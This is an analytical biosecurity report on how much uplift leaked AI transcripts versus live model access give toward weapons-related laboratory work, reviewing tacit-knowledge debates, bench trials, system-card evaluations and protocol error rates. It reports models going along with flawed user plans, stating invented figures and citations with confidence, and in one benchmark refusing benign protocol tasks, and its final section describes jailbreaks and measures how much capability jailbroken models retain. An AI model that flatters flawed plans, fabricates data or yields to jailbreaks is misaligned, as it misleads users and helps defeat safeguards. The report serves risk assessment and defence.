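The gap between leaked transcripts and live assistance is widest in the second row, which includes the laser's overlong wire, the sapphire's short thread and the shorter pumping time used in Moscow. A good live assistant, told that the component was on the bench, might have suggested moving it. But a model's information about the setup is limited to what the user reports or shows it. The scientists Collins studied solved this problem by watching each other work, which let them notice things their colleagues would never have thought to mention.

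The gap disappears in the bottom row. Collins's example of uncognised knowledge is the ability to speak one's native language correctly without knowing how. He thought people could pass on such abilities only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models have since learned to write fluently from text, so a machine can evidently pick up some rules that nobody stated. But a model may pick up an expert's sense of what to try next and still be no better than the expert at explaining it.

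Bodily skill belongs mostly in the lower rows, and it also limits what the rest of the advice is worth. Suppose someone is learning to blow glass. Let *k* be the chance that they know what to do at each stage, and *h* the chance that their hands can do it. If the two are independent, they succeed with probability *kh*. Live assistance that raises *k* from *k*ₜ (with the text alone) to *k*ₐ then adds

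*a* − *t* = *h*(*k*ₐ − *k*ₜ)

Suppose the text alone gives someone a 20% chance of knowing what to do, and live assistance raises it to 60%. For someone with practised hands (*h* = 90%), live assistance raises the chance of success from 18% to 54%, a gain of 36 points. For a beginner (*h* = 10%), it raises the chance from 2% to 6%, a gain of only 4 points. Live assistance therefore helps most when someone is good with their hands but new to the particular job, such as a trained technician or a student with some laboratory experience. A real expert might gain less, because they could fill the gaps in the text themselves.

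In the formula, talking to a model leaves *h* unchanged. This probably underestimates live assistance, since a learner who finds out why an attempt went wrong will practise more efficiently. SecureBio's estimates suggest that supervision might cut the time needed to learn a simple manual technique from weeks to days, so a person with only a saved text would lose a few weeks compared with someone who has an experienced colleague in the room. A chatbot would presumably save less time than the colleague. For skills that take years to learn, a good teacher could save much more time, but those skills are also the hardest to teach through a screen.

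A learner also needs to know that the method works. One physicist told Collins that starting a certain laser took so much patience that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it did. The Glasgow team kept going through months of failure because they had come to trust the Moscow scientist. Someone following an untested AI-written protocol can't know whether another month of practice will help or the protocol is wrong. A live model can encourage them to continue, but it hasn't carried out the protocol either.

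Collins proposed that scientists publish how many attempts a result took them, and how many it still took once they had learned the method. A tested manual could include these numbers, but a chatbot could give them only if someone had recorded them.

### Where the three camps disagree

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects step 3 for beginners. In her view, even error-free instructions are just more explicit data and "do not confer necessary laboratory skills" or the expertise to adapt a procedure to local conditions. She adds that someone without training can't tell whether an AI's advice is right, and the repeated wrong choices in the Active Site trial seem to support this. She accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems. If she is right, a beginner gets little from the text and little more from the model, so *b*, *t* and *a* are close together and a later refusal makes little difference.

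She is persuasive about skill but less so about local conditions, because a user can describe their own laboratory to a model. The advice may still be wrong, but unlike a page of general instructions, it can be tailored to that laboratory, which is the main advantage of being able to ask.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) think tacit knowledge is overrated as a barrier. They break technical success down into elements that a model can describe in words, drawing partly on the case of a Norwegian extremist who taught himself to make a bomb. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a virology task and judged the guidance accurate. All three are now far behind the best models, so the objection that they were too weak would now matter little. But nobody in the study had to act on the guidance, so it tested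 only whether a model can say the right things.

If they are right that words can convey most of what an attacker needs, later refusals are less valuable, because a user can save the words. The saved text would be nearly as useful as access to the model for any reader whose problems resemble the original user's. SecureBio's position also makes later refusals less valuable, because a reader who can pick up the basic skills through a few weeks' practice depends less on having a model to ask. Neither view lends much support to the claim that a transcript helps little and access helps a lot, although both imply that the overall danger is greater than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks.

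Part of the disagreement is about what counts as tacit knowledge. Revill and Jefferson, who study the concept's role in bioterrorism policy, call it "somewhat slippery". *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* explains that, for Brent and McKelvey, knowledge stops being tacit once someone can express it in words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that analysts who reduce tacit knowledge to a set of laboratory tips leave most of it out of their definition. Both sides could agree that a model can pass on a particular tip and still disagree about whether doing so overcomes a tacit-knowledge barrier.

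The two sides also mean different things by "making a weapon". SecureBio's scientists discuss whether a non-expert could complete laboratory protocols for producing a pathogen. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley means the whole process, including large-scale production, stabilisation and delivery, and argues that each stage needs its own skills. Basic laboratory work could therefore be fairly easy to learn even if a finished weapon is still very hard to make.

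Other disagreements are about facts. SecureBio describes communal knowledge as coordinated expertise and argues that it can still consist of things someone could write down or practise. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that a team knows things no single member fully possesses, and that this knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up. If she is right, neither a transcript nor a chatbot can replace the team. The two sides also disagree about how far basic skills can take an attacker.

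The barrier can also change after a transcript leaks. Collins describes how difficult procedures become routine as scientists share what they know, discover why their habits work, and build the hard parts into ready-made equipment. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has already partly eroded some tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counters, according to a podcast summary from George Mason University (2024), that new tools, including AI, create problems that take new expertise to solve. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly found that Iraq needed time to learn to use key equipment it had bought for its nuclear programme. But if a new tool does make a difficult step routine, an old transcript becomes more useful.

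## Measured uplift from live assistance

Experiments can test some of these claims. Several teams have compared people with a live model to people with only the internet, which measures *a* − *b*, the whole uplift. The gains have been large for work at a computer and much smaller in the laboratory.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The Active Site trial is the largest test of physical work so far. From June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices work in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Nobody had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. The team randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers,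 the filters that normally block hazardous answers.

The five tasks used low-risk materials to stand in for the laboratory work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. The last task was measuring an amount of RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

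The team blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search results. In a final survey, 4 of the 76 reported occasionally using AI anyway, but excluding those four didn't change the conclusions. Everyone took the same four-hour course in using language models before the team assigned the groups.

The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), and so did five people with only the internet (6.6%). Too few people succeeded to tell which group did better. One more success in the model group would have made the two rates nearly identical.

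A summary by Active Site gives the results for each task:

| Task | Internet and models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The biggest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. If models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would still appear about 6% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. The test was also fairly lenient, because the team checked only for gains and did not adjust for testing several tasks. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a difference that met the standard. But people may drop out because their work is going badly, so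 the comparison that includes everyone is more trustworthy. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimate that a novice with a model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a novice with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If someone had a 10% chance of success with the internet alone, a model would change that to about 14%, with a range from 7% to 26%. The benefit is most likely modest, but the data are also compatible with a slightly lower chance of success or a worrying increase.

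Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote in a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters the team consulted and led several to lower their estimates of the risk. They had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. At 27%, about 21 people in the model group would have succeeded, but four did. However, the 2.25-fold relative gain they predicted still falls within the pooled interval for the core tasks (0.69 to 2.35). The trial is therefore strong evidence that novices in 2025 rarely completed this work, with or without a model, but much weaker evidence that models make little difference to those who try.

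Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed every step except the last one in DNA assembly. (Active Site's summary counts 17 steps, with the model group ahead at 16.) These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a few people who get far can put their group ahead at many steps. Using a better measure, how far each person got, the team estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task.

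Some of this progress came early. In DNA assembly, people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, although they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A saved answer could also help someone choose a method and draw up a first list of materials, so a transcript might provide much of the early lead. The trial cannot confirm this because every model user could ask follow-up questions from the start.

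### How the novices used the models

Participants with access to AI models used them more than any single website and made fewer internet searches than the other group. Their use ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, though this comparison slightly favors YouTube because participants could spread their questions over several models.

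Like a saved text, a video can't answer questions, so its popularity suggests that fixed material can help a lot when it shows how to do something. This applies less to a leaked transcript, which is mostly words. Videos also gave the internet group a strong source of practical help, which left the models less to add.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so hard work probably doesn't fully explain why the model users lost confidence.

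The team looked at whether some kinds of people benefited more than others from having a model. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this analysis, they found no clear difference by reasoning ability, previous experience of biology or previous use of AI. Each category had so few participants that the analysis could easily have missed a difference. The trial excluded trained technicians, so the analysis also can't show how much a model would help them.

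### A ten-person pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the only other bench trial with comparable published detail, and it is far smaller. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no wet-lab experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. The work took three days, and each person had up to two attempts.

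Three of the five people in the model group finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group. After the second attempt, the totals were four in the model group and three in the internet group. A laboratory test of the finished samples then confirmed the protein for three people in the model group and two in the internet group. Even the first-attempt gap is weak evidence, because a gap at least that wide in the model's favour would appear about a quarter of the time if the model made no difference.

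The researchers also had an expert give brief guidance to participants who were stuck, such as help writing another prompt, so the internet group had some live assistance from a human. That group's total rose from one success to three after the guidance and a second attempt, while the model group's rose by only one. This is consistent with help in diagnosing failures being valuable, but practice alone might explain the improvement, and the model group had fewer failures left to fix.

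### Problems solved at a computer

Gains have been much larger on tasks that end with a written answer or a computer file. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between using several models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did a single programming or design task in one of these two conditions.

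Average accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues report this as a 4.16-fold gain in the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Active Site's 1.42 is instead a ratio of the chances of success. Measured that way, the gain here is about 3.4-fold, still far larger than Active Site's gain at the bench. On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while experts, who could use the internet but had at most half an hour per question, scored 22%.

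Participants recorded their best answer at regular intervals. Scores improved over time on most tasks for people with models but stayed largely flat for people without them, which suggests that continued access helped beyond the first reply. Zhang and colleagues also had language models assess the written responses without being told who had used AI. By that assessment, access to models increased the correction of major errors by 37 percentage points, although the interval is very wide (6 to 67 points).

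On one task, however, an expert-level virology design problem, people with models scored lower (53%) than people without them (58%), though the difference is small enough to be chance. Everyone given this task received the published research paper that described the underlying method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this paper removed the advantage of having a model, because participants no longer had to find the key source and only had to interpret it.

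This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring *a* − *t*, the gain from a live model for someone who already has a good document. Here the gain was about zero. But the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, and the models didn't receive the paper and sometimes refused to help with this task. Even without those problems, the study would measure only what a model adds to a document, because measuring what the document itself adds (*t* − *b*) would require a third group without the paper. The document was also a scientific publication rather than a chatbot's answer.

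### Trained scientists

Someone with relevant training may gain more from a model, because they can ask better questions and recognise a useful answer. Anthropic tests this before it releases new models, although participants only write plans, which nobody carries out. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, covers several such exercises.

In one exercise, ten chemists with PhDs worked separately on plans involving a new chemical agent, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic describes the uplift over the internet-only group as significant, though most ratings were moderate. The plans looked plausible on paper but relied on untested physics and faced problems with larger-scale production that the model couldn't solve. In another exercise, five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an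 experienced AI user, planned a biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but evaluators who tested the plans on paper found at least one critical gap in each. Because there were so few participants and some ratings came from the teams themselves, these results show little more than the direction of the effect.

The most impressive result came from a harmless exercise on protecting crops from disease. Six biologists each worked with an AI expert for 16 hours. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three pairs without a specialist outscored all the pairs with one, apparently because the model supplied much of the specialist knowledge that the general microbiologists lacked. Independent graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools.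 No pair worked without the model, so the time saved is an estimate rather than a measured difference.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic ran a virology protocol trial and a planning exercise for Claude Mythos Preview, an older model. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, participants in the protocol trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol with either model.

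The latest results are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's account of two more 16-hour exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. Most participants (13 of 16 in one exercise and 14 of 16 in the other) said they could not have finished in the time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

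The estimate of 15 days comes from different tasks than the crop exercise, so it does not mean that progress has reversed. It measures labour saved, not an increase in the chance of success. Saving three weeks on a report that experts consider infeasible may not bring anyone closer to a working result.

### How Anthropic rates its current models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known weapon with catastrophic potential and then use it. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

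Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having passed CB-1, though it acknowledged that it is hard to be fully confident either way. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a similar assessment, as does its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model it found only modestly different from Mythos 5.1. Anthropic again decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that these exercises would reveal in advance when a model will.

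*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* supports Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 but criticises how much that conclusion depends on the subjective judgments of a few experts. The outside reviewers want larger trials with people and assessments by independent organisations.

A CB-1 rating is compatible with the Active Site result because the two rest on different evidence. The rating covers the whole process of planning, obtaining materials and using a weapon, and Anthropic bases it on tests of the model, expert judgments and written exercises. It is partly a precaution, since a company that waited for proof from a laboratory trial could release a dangerous model in the meantime. Active Site measured only whether novices could do the laboratory work, using models from a year earlier. Neither shows how well a novice with a 2026 model would perform in the laboratory.

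### Why the gains shrink at the bench

A written task requires only the right text, which a model can produce. Many participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues would have scored higher by copying more from the models. In a laboratory, a person also has to carry out the instructions, often without the tacit knowledge that would make them easy to follow, and can fail at many steps.

The two kinds of task also differ in how much the user must work out. Zhang and colleagues gave their participants questions that already contained the technical terms a model needs to give a good answer. Active Site's participants had a goal and equipment, and had to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues think this difference partly explains why high scores on written tests do not carry over to novices. In DNA assembly, the models' frequent wrong advice added to the difficulty.

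The trial's length probably mattered as well, because over 156 hours someone without a model can find much of what they could have learned from one on the first day. The six-day lead in cell culture suggests that part of the models' benefit was helping people reach the same point sooner. The difference in success might have been larger in a shorter trial and smaller in a longer one. Speed matters less to an attacker with months to spare than to a student with a deadline.

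Some of the contrast comes from reporting gains as ratios. In cell culture, 55% of the internet group succeeded, so even perfect help could not have raised the rate more than 1.8-fold. A baseline of 5%, as in the computer study, leaves room for a 20-fold gain. In percentage points, the cell culture gain (13.5) was slightly larger than the average gain on the computer tasks (about 12). But this does not explain the rest of the bench results, because the other tasks after the warm-up had low baselines and differences that ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6.

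Live assistance doesn't always produce large gains on written tasks either. In the Amazon study, participants only had to write attack plans, yet the biology plans showed no material uplift. Graders judged whole plans, which one serious flaw can spoil, whereas many of the questions used by Zhang and colleagues were multiple choice. The gain seems to depend on how much of the task a model can finish by itself, and a workable plan is harder to finish than a multiple-choice test.

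### Whether the 2025 results still hold

The models in the Active Site trial are now more than a year old. Two newer ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants only in August, when most of the work was over. Newer models no longer make some of the errors that held people back in DNA assembly, the only task in which the model group did worse. The main difficulty in that task was choosing the right sequences and materials, which better information can fix, so a repeat of the trial would probably find a larger gain there.

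Higher test scores are a weaker reason to expect a larger gain from newer models. *Section 2* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% and Mythos Preview scored 57% on the same test of practical virology, compared with 22% for experts. But Righetti points out that OpenAI's o3, one of the models the participants used, had already outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties before the trial began. If that advantage produced only a modest gain in lab work in 2025, a further rise in the same score may not produce a large one.

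Users may also have improved. Righetti suggests that many participants were slow to learn to use the models well, and that other developers might take months to build useful tools around a new model. Hong and colleagues mention AI systems built for biology, which make fewer mistakes in analysing genetic sequences and writing protocols. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that current models could do.

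Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and let people practise each one separately. The participants also had models without safety classifiers, which most people can't get from a developer's own service today. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5.2, which is open to everyone, has strong biology safeguards, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Live assistance with hazardous work could therefore be less helpful to an ordinary user now than it was in the trial, even though the underlying model is much better.

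The trial is still the best measurement of how live assistance affects novices in a laboratory, but it would not be safe to assume that its numbers will stay the same over time.

Repeating the trial with current models would be more useful than any adjustment to the old figures. Righetti puts the cost of the original at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. Four leading models came out while it was running, so he proposes holding such trials about twice a year instead of for every release.

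### The missing group

No published trial appears to have given one group a saved AI transcript and no model, so *t* remains unknown.

The existing trials do set a rough limit on what a later refusal could take away. If a saved text never leaves people worse off than the internet alone, then *t* is at least as large as *b*, and so

*a* − *t* ≤ *a* − *b*

In cell culture, the measured value of *a* − *b* was 13.5 percentage points, with considerable uncertainty. Taking the 2025 models away from novices who had kept a transcript would therefore have lowered their results by at most about 13.5 points. For the three core tasks together, the measured limit is about zero. The limit fails if the transcript misleads people, because *t* could then be lower than *b*. For example, someone who trusts a wrong protocol for weeks might do worse than someone who never saw it.

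### A three-group trial

A trial could measure *t* by comparing three groups: one with only the internet, one with a saved transcript, and one with a live model. The task could be growing cells or getting bacteria to make a harmless protein. The organisers would block AI tools for the first two groups, as Active Site did for its internet group.

The choice of transcript could decide the result, because an expert's polished conversation would favour the transcript group and a single careless answer would favour the live group. A fair solution is to have the live group work first, then give each person in the transcript group the complete record of one randomly chosen live user. Psychologists call this a yoked design. Both people see the same model output, but only the live user could ask questions. The organisers could also give extra participants the record of a successful user, since people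 who share transcripts may prefer ones that worked.

The table shows some possible results, with invented success rates.

| Internet | Internet and transcript | Internet and live model | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | 50% | The text gives nearly all the help, and a later refusal removes little of it |
| 30% | 32% | 50% | Being able to ask gives nearly all the help, and a later refusal could remove most of it |
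| 30% | 40% | 50% | The text and the access each give about half |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | The text misleads readers who have no model to correct it |
| 30% | 50% | 40% | Reading a finished conversation works better than having one |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | Neither helps with this task |

The fifth result has a plausible explanation. A live user spends time thinking of questions and waiting for answers, and may abandon a good approach after a confusing reply. Someone who has the whole record can read how the conversation ended before starting work. The last result would be the hardest to interpret, because a task that is too easy or too hard can hide a real difference.

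Trials therefore need to set the difficulty of the task carefully. The Los Alamos team recommends a task that few or no people can complete without AI, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But as Active Site found, if hardly anyone succeeds with AI either, the trial can't distinguish between the groups. A task that about a third of the internet group can finish would leave room for improvement while still allowing the trial to detect a difference. The Los Alamos team also suggests dividing the work into stages and letting everyone attempt each one, even if they failed the last. That would show whether a transcript helps mainly with planning and a live model mainly with repairs.

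A clear result would require more people than Active Site had. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 30% and 50% with the usual two-sided test, a trial needs about 90 people in each of three groups, or 270 in all. Telling 40% from 50% takes about 385 per group, or more than 1,100 in all. A trial of ordinary size could therefore show whether the text provides nearly all of the help or nearly none, but not its exact share. Recording how long people take and how far they get would provide more information from the same number of participants.

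The organisers could imitate a later refusal by withdrawing the model from a random half of the third group midway through and letting those people keep their saved conversations. If they then did as well as the people who still had the model, the saved text already contained the help they needed. If they failed at problems the others could solve, the difference would measure what they lost when the model stopped answering.

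## How often AI-written protocols are wrong or incomplete

A misleading transcript could leave its reader worse off than the internet alone would, so the value of *t* depends partly on how accurate transcripts are. Nobody seems to have measured the accuracy of leaked ones. But researchers have checked the advice models gave in the Active Site trial, experts have graded AI-assisted plans, and several teams have tested how well models write and correct laboratory protocols.

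### Four kinds of fault

Suppose a chatbot explains how to tile a shower. It may state something false, such as a drying time that is far too short. It may leave out a step, such as waterproofing the wall. It may give advice that is right in general but wrong for the user's setting, such as an adhesive that suits most walls but not this one. It may also make an error that the reader cannot detect, because a drying time of two hours looks as believable as twenty-four and the tiles will look fine until they come loose.

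An undetectable error can also be a false statement, an omission or unsuitable advice. A separate term is useful because a reader who doesn't suspect an error has no reason to look for a correction.

AI systems seem to omit or invent details more often than they get an operation wrong. *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026) compared 100 AI reconstructions of ten common genetic sequencing protocols with reference versions. In 88 of them, the AI system left out information it could have recovered, and in 77 it added unsupported information. Only 24 contained a wrong operation or applied one to the wrong target. These counts include even minor disagreements with the reference, so they don't show how many reconstructions would have failed in a laboratory.

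Some omissions probably wouldn't hinder an expert. On one of two long virology tasks, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77 out of 1, slightly below its predecessor's 0.81. Anthropic attributes the lower score to shorter answers that often skipped small sub-steps the marking scheme rewarded, not to a loss of capability. An expert would probably fill in those sub-steps without noticing, but a beginner might not know they existed.

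Even protocols written by people may not suit the user's setting. According to Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, scientists get a published protocol to work in their own laboratory through trial and error, adjusting it for different instruments and swapping in materials they already have. Benchling sells laboratory software, but its description agrees with what Collins found among laser builders. A leaked transcript can suit a new reader's laboratory less well than a published protocol, because the model may have tailored its advice to the original user's equipment, and the transcript may not make clear which parts were tailored.

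### What the trial's conversations contained

Hong and colleagues noticed that the models' usefulness in the Active Site trial varied by task. The models gave participants step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in DNA assembly they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Growing cells is a routine procedure that many sources describe. In DNA assembly, the right choice depended on the pieces in the trial's inventory, so a model had to work out the answer from their sequences.

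The original paper didn't count the mistakes. In a February 2026 post for METR, Luca Righetti raised the problem of how to find them in hundreds of pages of conversation. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of one decision, which of 17 pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. They chose it because it required no manual skill, the rest of the task depended on it, and a model with enough context should have been able to get it right. The participants' notebooks also recorded what they had done.

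The trial's original analysis found that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the right ones, but many had asked for several pieces, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues reconstructed each person's timeline and looked at what that person used in their last attempt. By this measure, 27 people (45%) used the wrong pieces and another four (7%) used the right pieces with the wrong method. The other 29 were following a plan that could have worked.

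This changes the likely explanation for the trial's low success rate. If 56 people had a workable plan and 12 succeeded, 21% of them managed the lab work, which suggests that poor technique stopped most of the others. If only 29 had a workable plan, the figure is 41%, and bad information accounts for many of the failures. At that rate, about 25 of the 60 participants would have succeeded if everyone had started with the right plan. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan may also have been more careful in the lab.

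Rodriguez and colleagues found frequent incorrect advice in the conversations, but some of the 52% who ended with an unworkable plan may have misread or ignored good advice, so that figure doesn't directly measure how often the models were wrong. People can also request the wrong materials without a model, since the internet group was about as likely to request the right ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models gave correct advice where mid-2025 models had recommended the wrong pieces and the wrong method. The older models were also much worse at handling low-quality prompts. A transcript's accuracy therefore depends on its date and the quality of the user's prompts. A beginner's conversation from the summer of 2025 is quite likely to contain this kind of mistake, more so than an expert's from late 2026.

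### Harder plans from current models

Getting one decision right is much easier than writing a whole protocol that works. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 50 harder DNA assembly problems drawn from scientists' notebooks. Each system received a request, files describing the starting materials and a set of analysis tools, and had up to two hours to write a protocol. A simulator then ran the protocol, which passed only if it yielded a single product that exactly matched the target.

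The best system, GPT-6 Astra, passed in 27% of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed in 19% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 16%, while the weakest system managed 4%. So current models may avoid the mistake that stopped many people in 2025 but still usually fail to write a complete plan for a difficult job.

The failures rarely came from misunderstanding the goal. Of Astra's 365 failed attempts, the simulator stopped only five because of a wrong sequence and 246 because of faults in the short pieces of DNA used to copy longer ones. Often two of these pieces looked suitable separately but couldn't work together, so checking the protocol line by line would not reveal the problem.

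Other failures came from overlooking the user's circumstances. In 11 of the 50 problems, the main difficulty was how someone had prepared the starting material, and systems often ignored this. In a separate set of problems about designing experiments, one task required five components. Of 39 designs, 38 had four of the components right, but none included the fifth, a control needed to interpret the result. Several systems mentioned the issue the control would have tested but still left the control out.

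The pass rates understate the models' ability in some ways. The problems were difficult, and the simulator rejected a protocol at the first fault, even one an experienced scientist could fix in a minute. Refusals also counted as failures, and Gemini 4 Argon refused about a fifth of the time. The models had to answer without asking the scientist any questions, so the test is a poor guide to live assistance. It is a fairly good guide to saved answers, because someone reading a saved answer can't ask questions either.

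Astra solved 36 of the 50 problems at least once in ten attempts at each. Ten saved answers to a problem might therefore include a good one even if most are wrong, but the reader would have no simulator to identify it.

### What expert graders found

Anthropic reports that experts who examined plans made with Claude Mythos 5 found four kinds of fault: critical gaps in the biology teams' plans, arithmetic mistakes, invented citations and data, and instructions for larger-scale production so general that only a trained chemist could carry them out. The biology protocols remained superficial until an expert refined them. Reviewers judged some of the outright errors serious enough to ruin the work if nobody caught them.

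The same experts were impressed by much of the model's work. Two biologists rated it at least as good as a knowledgeable specialist, and reviewers found its citations more accurate than those of earlier models. In chemistry, it was good at following standard procedures and suggesting corrections for known problems.

Two of the graders' other findings reduce the advantage of live assistance. The model did not reliably correct its errors when people pointed them out, and it tended to accept whatever plan the user proposed. When outside testers put scientific flaws into their requests, the model often noticed them but carried out the request anyway instead of advising the user to reconsider. Some errors in a transcript may therefore have come from the user, and a later reader could easily mistake them for the model's advice.

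The model also gave different estimates of the same quantity in separate sessions. Someone with live access might notice this by chance and become suspicious. A saved conversation is likely to show only one of the estimates, with no sign that the model might have given a different one in another session.

### Errors the reader cannot see

Anthropic's chemists found that Mythos 5 stated calculated figures with the same confidence whether it had taken them from a source, estimated them from nearby values or made them up. The only way to tell was to recalculate the figure independently, and a reader who can do that needs the text much less.

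Sivakumar and colleagues describe the same problem in their failed protocols. A typical one read as a complete, well-reasoned plan, and only someone who already knew what the experiment required could see what was wrong. They conclude that such systems are "convincing enough to mislead the users most likely to rely on them". Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer.

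Wrong answers can also make people less cautious. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI gave wrong advice. People with access to the AI almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, but nearly twice as confident.

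The effect was present both when people asked for the advice and when it appeared on the screen unrequested. The second case resembles reading a saved transcript, since the reader hasn't questioned the model. Marcoccia and colleagues found that rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes made people follow the AI less and answer more accurately, although they still declined less often than people without AI. Someone planning a dangerous project has a strong incentive to be right and may be more careful than these participants. But the experiments deliberately used only wrong advice, and people may trust a text that is mostly right even more.

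Physical work eventually reveals many errors, because the attempt fails. But a failure doesn't show which instruction was at fault.

### Whether jailbreaks make answers worse

Many hazardous answers come from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what its developer trained it or set its filters to refuse. A jailbreak can make the answer worse as well as making it possible. Researchers call the lost accuracy the jailbreak tax, and a more descriptive name is extraction loss:

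extraction loss = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly but only 60% when jailbroken, the extraction loss is 25%. Answers it gives without a jailbreak have no extraction loss, but they may still contain its usual errors.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, mostly at ETH Zurich, introduced the measure in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). They wanted to know whether jailbroken answers were any good, but judging something like a bomb design takes considerable expertise. So they made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and checked those answers against the known solutions. They counted only the cases in which the model answered, so refusals did not affect the measured loss of accuracy.

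Accuracy losses from the eight jailbreaks ranged from almost nothing to 92% on mathematics. Jailbreaks that were about equally good at getting an answer could differ greatly in how much they reduced accuracy. Larger models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. In one example, a jailbroken model answered 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20, and it explained its arithmetic in such detail that a reader who couldn't do the sum would have had no reason to doubt it.

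These results suggested that extraction loss might offer some protection even when a jailbreak succeeds, but newer results make this much less likely for the strongest models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using five sets of harmless science questions. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model tested, when it could reason for as long as possible.

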